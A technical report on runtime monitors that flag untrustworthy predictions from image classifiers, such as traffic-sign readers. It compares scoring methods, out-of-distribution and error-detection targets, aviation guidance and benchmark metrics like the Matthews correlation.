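# Runtime safety monitors for image and tabular classifiers: benchmarking them and setting their detection thresholds

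## What a runtime monitor does

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "speed limit 50", or a row of a hospital table "high risk" or "low risk". A runtime monitor is a second component that checks a trained classifier in use and raises an alarm when a prediction should not be trusted. Engineers add one because a standard neural-network classifier outputs one of its classes for any input, even one that fits none of them. In *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert (2018) report that a network trained on everyday photographs labeled a completely black image "web site" and random noise "tennis ball".

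This problem occurs on real roads. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) used video from Indian roads to test a model that recognizes 41 classes of traffic sign. The model found and correctly named 75% of the signs in dense city traffic, 69% in rain, and 37% in a video of unusual signs. Some of the unusual signs were familiar kinds with odd shapes or lettering, and others were kinds absent from the training data.

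Suppose a car with such a system drives into fog. The signs still belong to known classes, but contrast drops and the classifier makes more mistakes. A monitor could detect the change from the images alone, and the car could slow down or use the speed limits in its map until the view clears.

The car may also pass a kind of sign that was not in the training data. Every class the system knows is then wrong, so the best a monitor can do is block the answer. Mishra and colleagues' system correctly left one unfamiliar directional board as "unknown", but it labelled a large decorative board, which was not a road sign at all, as "direction" with 89% confidence. As a safeguard, the system commits to a label only when its average confidence over recent frames exceeds 60%. The decorative board easily exceeds that threshold, and the safeguard would then keep the wrong label in place. As a remedy, Mishra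 and colleagues suggest scores based on energy or on distance to known examples.

A classifier can also misread an ordinary sign that is clean and well lit, for example by taking a 50 for an 80. A monitor that looks for unusual images has no basis for flagging this error, so it needs some indication that the classifier is uncertain. Some of these errors are harmless. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades misreadings by severity and assigns the lowest grade, no safety risk, to mistaking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign.

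### From score to reaction

The classifier receives an input $x$ and outputs a label. The monitor computes a number for the same input, the score $s(x)$, and compares it with a fixed number, the threshold $\tau$. In the formal terms of Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, the monitor is itself a classifier with two answers:

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (alarm)} & \text{if } s(x) > \tau \\ 0 \text{ (silence)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

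A higher score means a more suspicious input. Many papers instead compute a confidence, which is lower for more suspicious inputs. Changing its sign turns it into a score.

A monitor's alarm has an effect only if something reacts to it. The simplest reaction is to discard the prediction, as *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) assumes in its tests. The system can also ask a person to decide, or go to a safe state, such as stopping the car. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the whole design process, warns that handing control to a driver is hazardous when the situation demands a fast response, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. If the system can tell what went wrong, it can react less drastically, for example by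 switching to a backup sensor when a camera fails, or by giving a more general label, such as "vehicle" instead of "car" or "truck". According to the survey, most studies cover only the alarm and not the reaction to it.

Reacting to alarms also reduces availability, the share of time the system can do its job. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) compared several monitors and found that some raised so many false alarms that the driver would have to take over repeatedly. Two of them improved safety no more than a monitor that raised alarms at random.

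### What can go wrong with the inputs

Engineers use the word "threat" for a kind of input change that can cause errors. The terminology varies, but most lists of threats contain the same items.

- **New class:** the right answer is not among the classifier's classes. A dog crosses the road in front of a system that has no class for dogs.
- **Covariate shift:** the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as in fog, snow or dusk.
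- **Noise:** small sensor faults or interference degrade the image but leave it readable.
- **Sensor failure:** the damage is so severe that the content is gone, as in a black frame.
- **Adversarial attack:** someone alters the input on purpose to cause an error, for instance by painting black lines on a road so that the system takes them for lane markings.

Noise and sensor failure call for different reactions, because software can often clean up a noisy image but can't recover anything from a black frame. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues adds semantic shift, where a known object appears with unfamiliar attributes or in an unfamiliar position, such as pedestrians in winter coats for a detector trained on summer data, or an overturned truck. Neither denoising nor a backup camera helps with semantic shift. The survey also includes ordinary errors on familiar inputs, like the misread 50,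 among the things a monitor has to handle.

### Where a monitor can look

**The input.** A monitor can examine the raw image before the classifier has done anything with it. One common method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving software, works this way: *MarMot* (2023) describes how its autoencoder learns from the same images as the driving network. The autoencoder becomes good at rebuilding that sort of image and stays bad at others, so the rebuilding error serves as the score. *DeepGuard* (2021) measures it as the mean squared difference between the $n$ pixel values $x_i$ and their rebuilt versions $\hat{x}_i$:

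$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Such a score can give early warning. In the original SelfOracle experiments, *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) found signs of trouble in images up to six seconds before the car misbehaved. However, the autoencoder and the classifier are different networks and may have learned different things, so the classifier can misclassify an image that the autoencoder rebuilds perfectly.

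**The internal values.** A neural network turns its input into successive lists of numbers, called activations, and the later lists tend to be similar for inputs of the same class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far a new input's activations $h(x)$ lie from those of the nearest class. From the training data they compute the mean activation $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much the activations normally vary and how they vary together. With the sign turned so that high is suspicious, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

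$$s(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales deviations relative to the activations' normal spread. If the activations vary independently, a deviation of 2 in one of them adds 4 to the score when its variance is 1, but only 1 when its variance is 4.

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a cruder method that needs no covariance. It records the lowest and highest value of each neuron over the correctly classified training images of a class, and these ranges form a box. In the paper's two-neuron example, one class has a box from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. When the network predicts that class, the monitor accepts activations of (0.02, 0.30) but raises an alarm at (0.30, 0.45), even though those values are normal for the other class. In practice each class gets several boxes,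 one per cluster of activations. The factor by which a box must grow to contain the new point gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer.

**The output.** The last layer of a classifier gives one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into values that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The largest class probability is the "confidence" that systems usually report, and $s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$ is the oldest score still in wide use. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A randomly chosen correctly classified image had higher confidence than a randomly chosen misclassified one 93% of the time. But the misclassified images still averaged 80% confidence, and a digit classifier averaged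 91% confidence on pure noise.

Softmax throws something away, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 99.95%, and so do logits of 5, −3 and −4. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the overall level:

$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

With the constant $T$ at 1, the two examples have energies of about −10 and −5, and the second is more suspicious because its energy is higher. Liu and colleagues compare a familiar photograph with an unfamiliar picture of a house number. The softmax confidences were almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They also tested six sets of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass. Monitors using softmax confidence missed 51% of the unfamiliar images on average,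 and those using energy missed 33%.

The 2025 survey advises against ranking the methods from such figures. Published results conflict, and nobody has a reliable rule for which layer to monitor. Output scores take little compute and have shown promise for detecting new classes, covariate shift and attacks, but they seem to do worse at finding the classifier's actual errors.

### One input or a window

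Each of these scores is for a single input. Another kind of monitor collects a batch of recent inputs, called a window, and compares it with a reference set of trusted data. Sun and Lampert's monitor measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the confidences in the window and in the reference set, and raises an alarm when chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

Waiting for more inputs gives a monitor stronger statistical evidence. One sign read with 70% confidence proves little, since familiar signs produce such values too. Sun and Lampert note that a single suspicious input can be identified with certainty only if the familiar and unfamiliar values do not overlap at all. But if readings near 70% normally make up 5% of the total and suddenly make up 30% of the last 200, something has changed. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution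 Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, found that single-input scores that take little compute can miss such changes, even when a test compares their average over a whole window with the training data.

A window monitor is therefore suited to detecting a film of dirt slowly spreading over a lens, but not one unknown sign among 200, because the other 199 outweigh it and the car may have passed it before the window fills. It also misses ordinary misreadings that occur at their usual rate, since the reference set contains them in the same proportion. Neither kind of monitor can detect a change in the correct answer. If a road authority gave an existing sign a new meaning, every image would look as before, and only new labels would reveal the errors.

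### Four outcomes and four rates

Each time a monitor judges a prediction, it catches a bad case, misses one, raises a false alarm, or correctly stays silent. Researchers disagree over whether a "bad case" means an input from outside the training distribution (out-of-distribution, OOD) or one that the monitored classifier gets wrong (out-of-model-scope, OMS). The invented counts here use the second meaning and cover 1,000 sign readings.

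| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 80 caught | 20 missed | 100 |
| Classifier right | 90 false alarms | 810 rightly silent | 900 |

Recall is the share of bad cases that trigger an alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that trigger no alarm, 810 of 900, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do trigger one, 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms triggered by bad cases, 80 of 170, or 47%.

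Precision depends on how common errors are, and the other three rates do not. If the same monitor is used with a better classifier that misreads only 10 signs in 1,000, it catches 8 errors and raises 99 false alarms. Its precision falls to about 7%, though the monitor is no worse. In a real test on German traffic signs, the monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) raised an alarm on 4.58% of inputs when the data had not shifted, and 54.54% of those alarms were for misclassifications, somewhat above the 47% in the invented example.

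Papers differ in whether they call familiar or unfamiliar inputs "positive". Liu and colleagues treat familiar inputs as the positive class, so their "false positive rate" is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor fails to flag, which this report calls misses.

### Why the threshold trades one error for the other

Wrong predictions tend to score higher than correct ones, but the scores overlap, so any threshold will miss some wrong predictions or flag some correct ones. For example, the scores of correct predictions might follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of wrong predictions a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.

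| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |

Raising the threshold puts more correct readings below it, which reduces false alarms, but also more misreadings, which lets more errors through. Only a score that separates the two groups better can lower both rates. If the two curves were 3 apart instead of 2, a threshold of 1.5 would bring both rates down to 7%.

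The box monitor has the same trade-off, since enlarging the boxes is equivalent to raising the threshold. On handwritten digits, with five classes known and five unknown, Henzinger and colleagues found that boxes 9% larger eliminated false alarms but accepted some unknown digits that the tighter boxes would have caught. On German traffic signs, where they had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the boxes came out too tight, so they enlarged them by 10%.

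## Unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions: what the monitor should catch

Before testing a monitor, testers have to decide whether it should catch unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions. Suppose a car drives into fog, the classifier still reads a 50 speed-limit sign correctly, and the monitor raises an alarm. That counts as a success if the monitor is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs, but as a false alarm if it is meant to catch wrong predictions. If the classifier then reads a clean, well-lit 50 sign as an 80 and the monitor raises no alarm, it has missed an error, though it was right to stay silent if its job is to catch unfamiliar inputs.

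### The two targets

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define both targets formally. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer for an input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer. The scope of the classifier is the set of inputs it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Everything else is out-of-model-scope (OMS), and a perfect error monitor raises an alarm on exactly those inputs:

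$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{D}_f \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the out-of-distribution (OOD) target, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ takes the place of $\mathcal{D}_f$. It contains all inputs from the distribution that produced the training data:

$$m^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Only the OMS target depends on the classifier. If engineers retrain the network, its errors change, and so do the inputs the monitor should catch under that target. A tester can score any detection method, such as the Mahalanobis distance or the energy score, against either the OMS or the OOD target.

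| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Both targets: no alarm | OMS: alarm. OOD: no alarm |
| **Unfamiliar input** | OMS: no alarm. OOD: alarm | Both targets: alarm |

Flagging unfamiliar inputs and flagging wrong predictions lead to different decisions in two of the four possible cases. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor lowers availability when it rejects an unfamiliar input that the classifier labels correctly, and it reduces safety when it accepts a familiar input that the classifier gets wrong. If the unfamiliar inputs all belong to new classes, only the second case can occur, because the classifier has no correct label to give them.

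### Where "unfamiliar" begins

The OMS target has a clear boundary for anyone with labelled data, since a prediction is either right or wrong, but the OOD target has no clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps and tested the same network on each version. Its accuracy was 0.937 on the originals, 0.804 at brightness factor 2, 0.552 at factor 3 and 0.379 at factor 4. It is unclear whether the images at factor 2 are out of distribution, because they look different and cause three times as many errors, yet the network still classifies four out of five correctly. At factor 4 even the correct label becomes doubtful, and Guérin and colleagues ask whether one washed-out photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

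Ordinary test images don't provide a firm boundary either. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that a new image almost never lies in the convex hull of the training images, meaning that no weighted average of training images reproduces it. In that strict sense, a classifier has to extrapolate even for ordinary images.

Researchers get around this with a convention. They count the test images that belong with the training data as familiar and another set, which they pick or make, as unfamiliar. The result then depends on the unfamiliar set they use.

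Guérin and colleagues also consider a more precise definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a stated level. With the level at 0.75, factor 2 would be in distribution and factor 3 would be OOD. But this definition applies only to sets of images, so it could suit only a monitor that evaluates a window of images. It also depends on the classifier, which makes it similar to the OMS target.

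### A perfect OOD detector still misses errors

If unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions mostly coincided, it would hardly matter which of them the monitor was meant to catch. Guérin and colleagues tested whether they coincide, using three familiar datasets: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial attacks. They used two network designs with each of the 27 pairings, which gave 54 cases.

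Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which was easy because they knew which set each image came from. The detector rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one, and they measured how well those decisions matched the classifier's errors.

With new classes, the median recall for errors was below 0.93, so in most of those cases even a flawless detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was worse for altered images and for attacks. Precision was perfect for new classes but considerably lower for the other two, because the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

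We can see how this happens from the brightness figures. In a set of 10,000 original photographs and 10,000 changed ones, the network would misclassify 630 of the originals, and a perfect OOD detector would accept all 630.

| Changed images | Errors among them | Share of all errors caught | Share of alarms that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 1,960 | 76% | 20% |
| Brightness factor 3 | 4,480 | 88% | 45% |
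| Brightness factor 4 | 6,210 | 91% | 62% |
| New classes | 10,000 | 94% | 100% |

The perfect detector does worst when the change is mild. It also scores higher because half of the test images are unfamiliar. If only 100 of 10,000 images showed new classes, the network would make about 624 errors on the other 9,900, and the detector would catch 100 of the 724 errors, or 14%. On a road where unknown signs are rare, recall could therefore be far below the test's 0.93.

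### The best monitor depends on the target

A tester might accept all this and still use OOD results to pick the best monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on the same 54 cases. Four were the Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor, softmax confidence and energy. The other two were softmax confidence and energy, each combined with ReAct, which clips the highest activations before the network computes its logits. For each pair of monitors, they used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one beat the other across the cases more consistently than chance would explain.

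The monitors ranked differently depending on whether the target was unfamiliar images or wrong predictions. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for unfamiliar images. The benefit of ReAct was also clearest when the target was errors. An engineer who used the results for unfamiliar images to choose a monitor could therefore choose the wrong one for catching errors.

However, the box monitor had no tunable threshold, while the other five used the threshold that gave the best F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires knowing the right answers. Some of the box monitor's lead in recall may come from where its boxes happened to lie rather than from separating right and wrong predictions better.

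### Cleaning the monitor's training data

The choice of target also affects how to build a monitor. Engineers usually fit one to all of the classifier's training images, treating them as examples of normal inputs. This makes sense for the OOD target, since every training image is familiar by definition. But the classifier misclassifies some of its training images, and under the OMS target the monitor should reject those.

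Few training images are misclassified. The ResNet-34 network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. But even a handful can affect a box monitor, because each box must include its most extreme point. If a box runs from 0 to 0.04 on some neuron, one misclassified training image with a value of 0.30 widens it more than sevenfold, and the monitor then also accepts values between 0.04 and 0.30 on that neuron.

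Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple box monitor with and without the misclassified training images. Leaving them out raised average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, a small but consistent gain across the 54 cases (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹). Average precision fell slightly but still rounded to 0.68. The original box monitor already left such images out, which only requires running the classifier once over its training data. Guérin and colleagues expect this to help with threshold selection too, but they didn't test it.

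### Whether a classifier can recognize the unfamiliar

Guérin and colleagues want researchers to stop using the OOD target. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, keep it but reject most OOD detection methods. They object that activation-based monitors measure whether an input produces unusual activations, and logit-based monitors measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

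In one demonstration, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Scoring inputs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its activations for the two overlapped heavily.

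Larger networks have the same problem. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained a linear classifier on their activations for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Training on the unfamiliar images gave the classifier an unfair advantage, but it still couldn't separate the two groups cleanly on the harder sets. No monitor that uses only those activations can be expected to do much better.

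Where the activations did contain the difference, the monitor had trouble detecting it. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions in the activations, which improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't select them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

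The OMS target only partly avoids these difficulties. If the network calls a dog a cat, the input is unfamiliar and the prediction is wrong, and a monitor that uses the same activations will probably miss it under either target. The OMS target does help with familiar inputs that are ambiguous. For example, a worn sign that could be a 50 or an 80 makes the classifier unsure. An alarm on that sign is false under the OOD target but may well catch an error under the OMS target. Softmax confidence is better suited to finding such errors than to recognizing a new class.

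Li and colleagues also examined common remedies, including ensembles, larger models, more training data and training with examples of outliers, but none removed the mismatch. Generative models, which learn what the inputs themselves look like, have their own limitations, so replacing the classifier's activations with a model of the inputs is not guaranteed to fix the problem.

### Reasons to keep the OOD target

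The case against OOD is strong when monitors are judged by how many errors they catch in a labelled test. It is weaker once the system is in use, because nobody labels each road sign as the car passes it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call the model's scope a purely theoretical definition because knowing it would require the correct answer for every possible input. Without those answers, an operator can still measure whether today's images are darker than the training images.

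A correct answer on a strange input may also be luck. Random guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes would be right 10% of the time. At brightness factor 4, the network gets 37.9% of its answers right, but some of these may be little better than guesses, and the OMS target treats an alarm on any of them as a mistake. Even well-founded answers can be fragile. The network gets 80% right at factor 2 but only 55% at the next brightness step. If the light is getting stronger, an alarm at factor 2 is useful even though most of the predictions it covers are correct.

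Aviation regulators want checks on operating conditions as well. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, lists what it expects a system to monitor:

- whether the inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the designers built the system, in both range and distribution;
- whether the outputs stay within the specified performance limits;
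- whether confidence in the outputs stays at the specified level.

To check both "range and distribution", a monitor needs to compare a window of inputs with the training data, because a range check on single images can miss a change in distribution. Suppose a landing system may operate from dawn to dusk, but dusk images were rare in training. If nearly all the images it receives in operation come from dusk, each one still passes the range check.

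Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, read more into the guidance. They describe supervision of environmental conditions as mandatory, together with a check that operating conditions match the training distribution. EASA's own wording is weaker, since the agency presents Issue 02 as a first set of objectives ahead of formal rules.

Those rules are not final. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet responded to them in September. In June, EASA (2026) announced that a draft of Issue 03, which adds systems that operate with little or no human involvement, was open for comment until 12 August 2026. For a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested questions to ask applicants, including how they detect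 both data drift and performance degradation after deployment. An applicant with only an OOD monitor or only an OMS monitor would have trouble answering that question fully.

### A monitor for each kind of trouble

Dario and colleagues don't choose between the targets. They divide the work among three monitors and separate them by what each one examines.

| Monitor | What it should catch | What it examines | Example from aircraft landing |
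|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Conditions the system was not designed for | Sensor readings and other data, usually with fixed rules | The aircraft is outside the permitted approach path |
| OOD | Permitted conditions that the training data did not cover | The inputs only | The image is brighter than almost all training images |
| OMS | Predictions that are wrong | The classifier's activations and outputs | The activations fall outside the boxes |

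ODD and OOD are easy to confuse. If designers intend a car to drive in fog but train it only on clear days, fog is inside the operating domain but outside the training distribution. Training data can also extend beyond the operating domain. Dario and colleagues found that 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in a public runway dataset met their definition of permitted landing conditions, and they removed the rest before training.

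Their OOD monitor is not allowed to look at the classifier. Unusual activations can come from a strange input or from a classifier that misinterprets a normal one, and the monitor couldn't distinguish the two. Under this rule, most methods that researchers call OOD detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance and energy, are really OMS monitors, and testers should score them on how well they detect the classifier's errors. This agrees with the objection from Li and colleagues, but it makes the OOD monitor's task hard. Simple properties such as brightness and saturation can reveal fog or glare, but they are little help in deciding whether a well-lit object belongs to a new class. Dario and colleagues accept that such cases need methods that can interpret the content of an image.

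The ODD and OOD monitors run before the prediction and the OMS monitor runs after it, so the OMS monitor mostly receives familiar inputs. In a runway-detection test, the three together caught more errors than any one alone, but they also rejected more correct predictions.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" (OMS) in a different sense, for inputs where the network's activations lack the features it needs for the task, such as runway edges. Its monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 at distinguishing image crops that contained the runway from crops that didn't. That is a useful check, but it doesn't directly measure how many wrong runway positions the monitor would catch when the runway is in view. Comparing published OMS results therefore requires first checking which inputs each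 study counted as bad.

### Let the reaction decide

The most practical way to choose a target is to start from what the system does after an alarm.

If the system responds to an alarm by discarding a single prediction and carrying on, the monitor should catch wrong predictions. For example, a car might ignore one sign reading and use the speed limit from its map instead. It gains nothing by ignoring a correct reading, however unusual the image was. The same holds when an alarm sends a single case, such as a row of a hospital table, to a person for review.

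If the alarm changes how the whole system operates, the monitor should target unfamiliar or forbidden conditions. Slowing down in fog protects a car against errors in the next twenty readings as well as the current one, so it makes little sense to count the alarm as false because the classifier got the first sign right. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are also the right target when an alarm saves images for later labelling and retraining, since an unfamiliar image is worth collecting even if the classifier recognized it.

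A system with both kinds of reaction needs a monitor for each, and the tester should score each monitor against its own target. A combined score could be high because the OOD monitor is good at detecting fog, even if the OMS monitor catches almost no errors.

Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar inputs in the evaluation set even when the monitor's target is errors, and note that researchers who study error detection rarely do so. For the sign reader, that means adding foggy signs and unknown signs to the clear ones and counting an alarm as correct only when the reading was wrong.

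## Building a benchmark for monitors of image classifiers

To test a monitor, engineers need ordinary images, images that contain a threat, and a record of what the classifier and the monitor did with each one. The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues covers everything from making the images to computing the scores. They adapted it from FARM (faults, activations, readouts and metrics), a method for testing fault-tolerant computers in which engineers cause faults on purpose and check whether the system copes. For an image classifier, the activations are ordinary images, the faults are threats such as fog, the readouts are the recorded outputs, and the metrics are the rates that testers compute from them.

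Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors of a small network in this way and concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than random alarms. The procedure is worth copying with a few changes, but the conclusion is much less secure because two of the monitors had badly set thresholds and some of the published numbers are inconsistent with each other.

### Preparing the images

A tester starts with clean images of the classes that the classifier knows. Neither the classifier nor the monitor may have been trained on these images, because networks are usually more confident about their own training images and the measured false-alarm rate would be too low. Ferreira and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which has 43 classes of German traffic sign, and held back 20% of the clean data for the benchmark.

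The tester then adds threats. The 2021 benchmark covers the five kinds listed earlier, from new classes to adversarial attacks. For new classes, Ferreira and colleagues mixed two datasets. Mixing German signs with Belgian signs made a hard test, and mixing them with CIFAR-10 photographs should have made an easy one. For adversarial attacks, they used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. They also applied 19 transformations, such as snow and rotation, to both datasets, each at two strengths on a scale from 1 to 5. They ended up with 79 test sets.

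Testers need several strengths of each transformation because a classifier starts to fail well before an image becomes unreadable. A monitor that reacts to fog only at strength 5 would do well in a test at that strength but miss the lighter fog in which the first errors occur. Fixed transformations also cover only what the tester thought of. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses a generative model to make plausible unfamiliar images, then searches for those that the monitor most confidently accepts. This gives a worst case, which an average over standard corruptions can hide.

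Data separation is easy to get wrong. Ferreira and colleagues transformed the entire original dataset, including the images that had trained the classifier, but their clean images were new to it, so the snowy and clean images differed in more than snow. A better design transforms only the held-back images, so that every snowy sign has a clean version of the same image.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a worse mistake in a test on documents. The monitor had to flag memos as unfamiliar, but both the classifier's training data and the monitor's fitting data contained memos. The monitor correctly treated them as familiar, so its AUROC was 0.326, well below chance (0.5). After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. When a monitor scores far below chance, the tester should therefore check the test set before concluding that the monitor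 is at fault.

### Running the stream and recording the outputs

The tester feeds the images to the system one at a time, in random order. The classifier gives its answer, the monitor inspects the image, the activations or the output, and an alarm cancels the answer. For each image, Ferreira and colleagues record the correct label, the classifier's answer, whether the monitor raised an alarm, and whether the outcome was good for the system. Also storing the monitor's score lets anyone compute the results for every threshold later without running the test again.

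Presenting the images in random order suits monitors that check one image at a time. A monitor that uses a window of consecutive images needs a stream in which the threat starts and then persists, because real fog lasts for minutes.

Each alarm then gets two marks, one for detection (whether the image contained a threat) and one for the system as a whole (whether the classifier's answer was wrong). The two marks always agree on images of new classes. Using both marks makes the framework a combination of the OOD and OMS views, as Dario and colleagues describe it.

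### Matthews correlation and critical-difference diagrams

To turn four outcomes into one number, Ferreira and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With $TP$ for caught cases, $TN$ for rightly silent ones, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for misses, it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect monitor gets an MCC of 1, one that is always wrong gets −1, and one whose alarms are unrelated to the threat gets about 0. In the invented sign reader example from earlier, the monitor caught 80 errors, missed 20, raised 90 false alarms and left 810 correct readings alone. Its MCC is 0.56 and its accuracy is 89%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have a higher accuracy, 90%, but an MCC of 0 by convention.

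For a comparison over many test sets, they rank the monitors on each set by MCC and average the ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, and a Nemenyi test gives the smallest gap between two monitors that counts as significant:

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of monitors, $N$ is the number of test sets, and $q$ is a constant, 2.343 for three monitors at 95% confidence. With 79 test sets the critical difference is 0.37, so monitors with average ranks of 1.8 and 2.1 would not differ significantly. A critical-difference diagram places the monitors on a line by average rank and joins those whose ranks differ by less than the critical difference.

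In the 2021 benchmark, no monitor was significantly better than another. The significance formula treats the 79 sets as independent, but nearly all of them are altered versions of the same two datasets, so even a significant gap would have been weaker evidence than it appeared in the diagram.

### What the three monitors scored

The classifier was LeNet, which has about 100,000 parameters and was already old and small in 2021. Ferreira and colleagues chose one monitor for each place that can be monitored.

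- **ALOOC** examines the input. It learns to rebuild images of each class and raises an alarm when the rebuilding error is large.
- **Outside-the-Box** examines the activations. It is the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues.
- **ODIN** examines the output. It divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature, before it applies softmax. It also makes a small change to the image that raises the classifier's confidence, which tends to help familiar images more than unfamiliar ones.

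On the sets with new classes, the nine MCC values ran from 0.01 to 0.23. Attacks gave −0.23 to 0.19. The results for heavy snow and heavy fog varied more:

| Test set | Monitor | False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, snow | ALOOC | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| | Outside-the-Box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| | ODIN | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | ALOOC | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
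| | Outside-the-Box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| | ODIN | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| GTSRB, snow | ALOOC | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| | Outside-the-Box | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| | ODIN | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GTSRB, fog | ALOOC | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.16 | −0.28 |
| | Outside-the-Box | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| | ODIN | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

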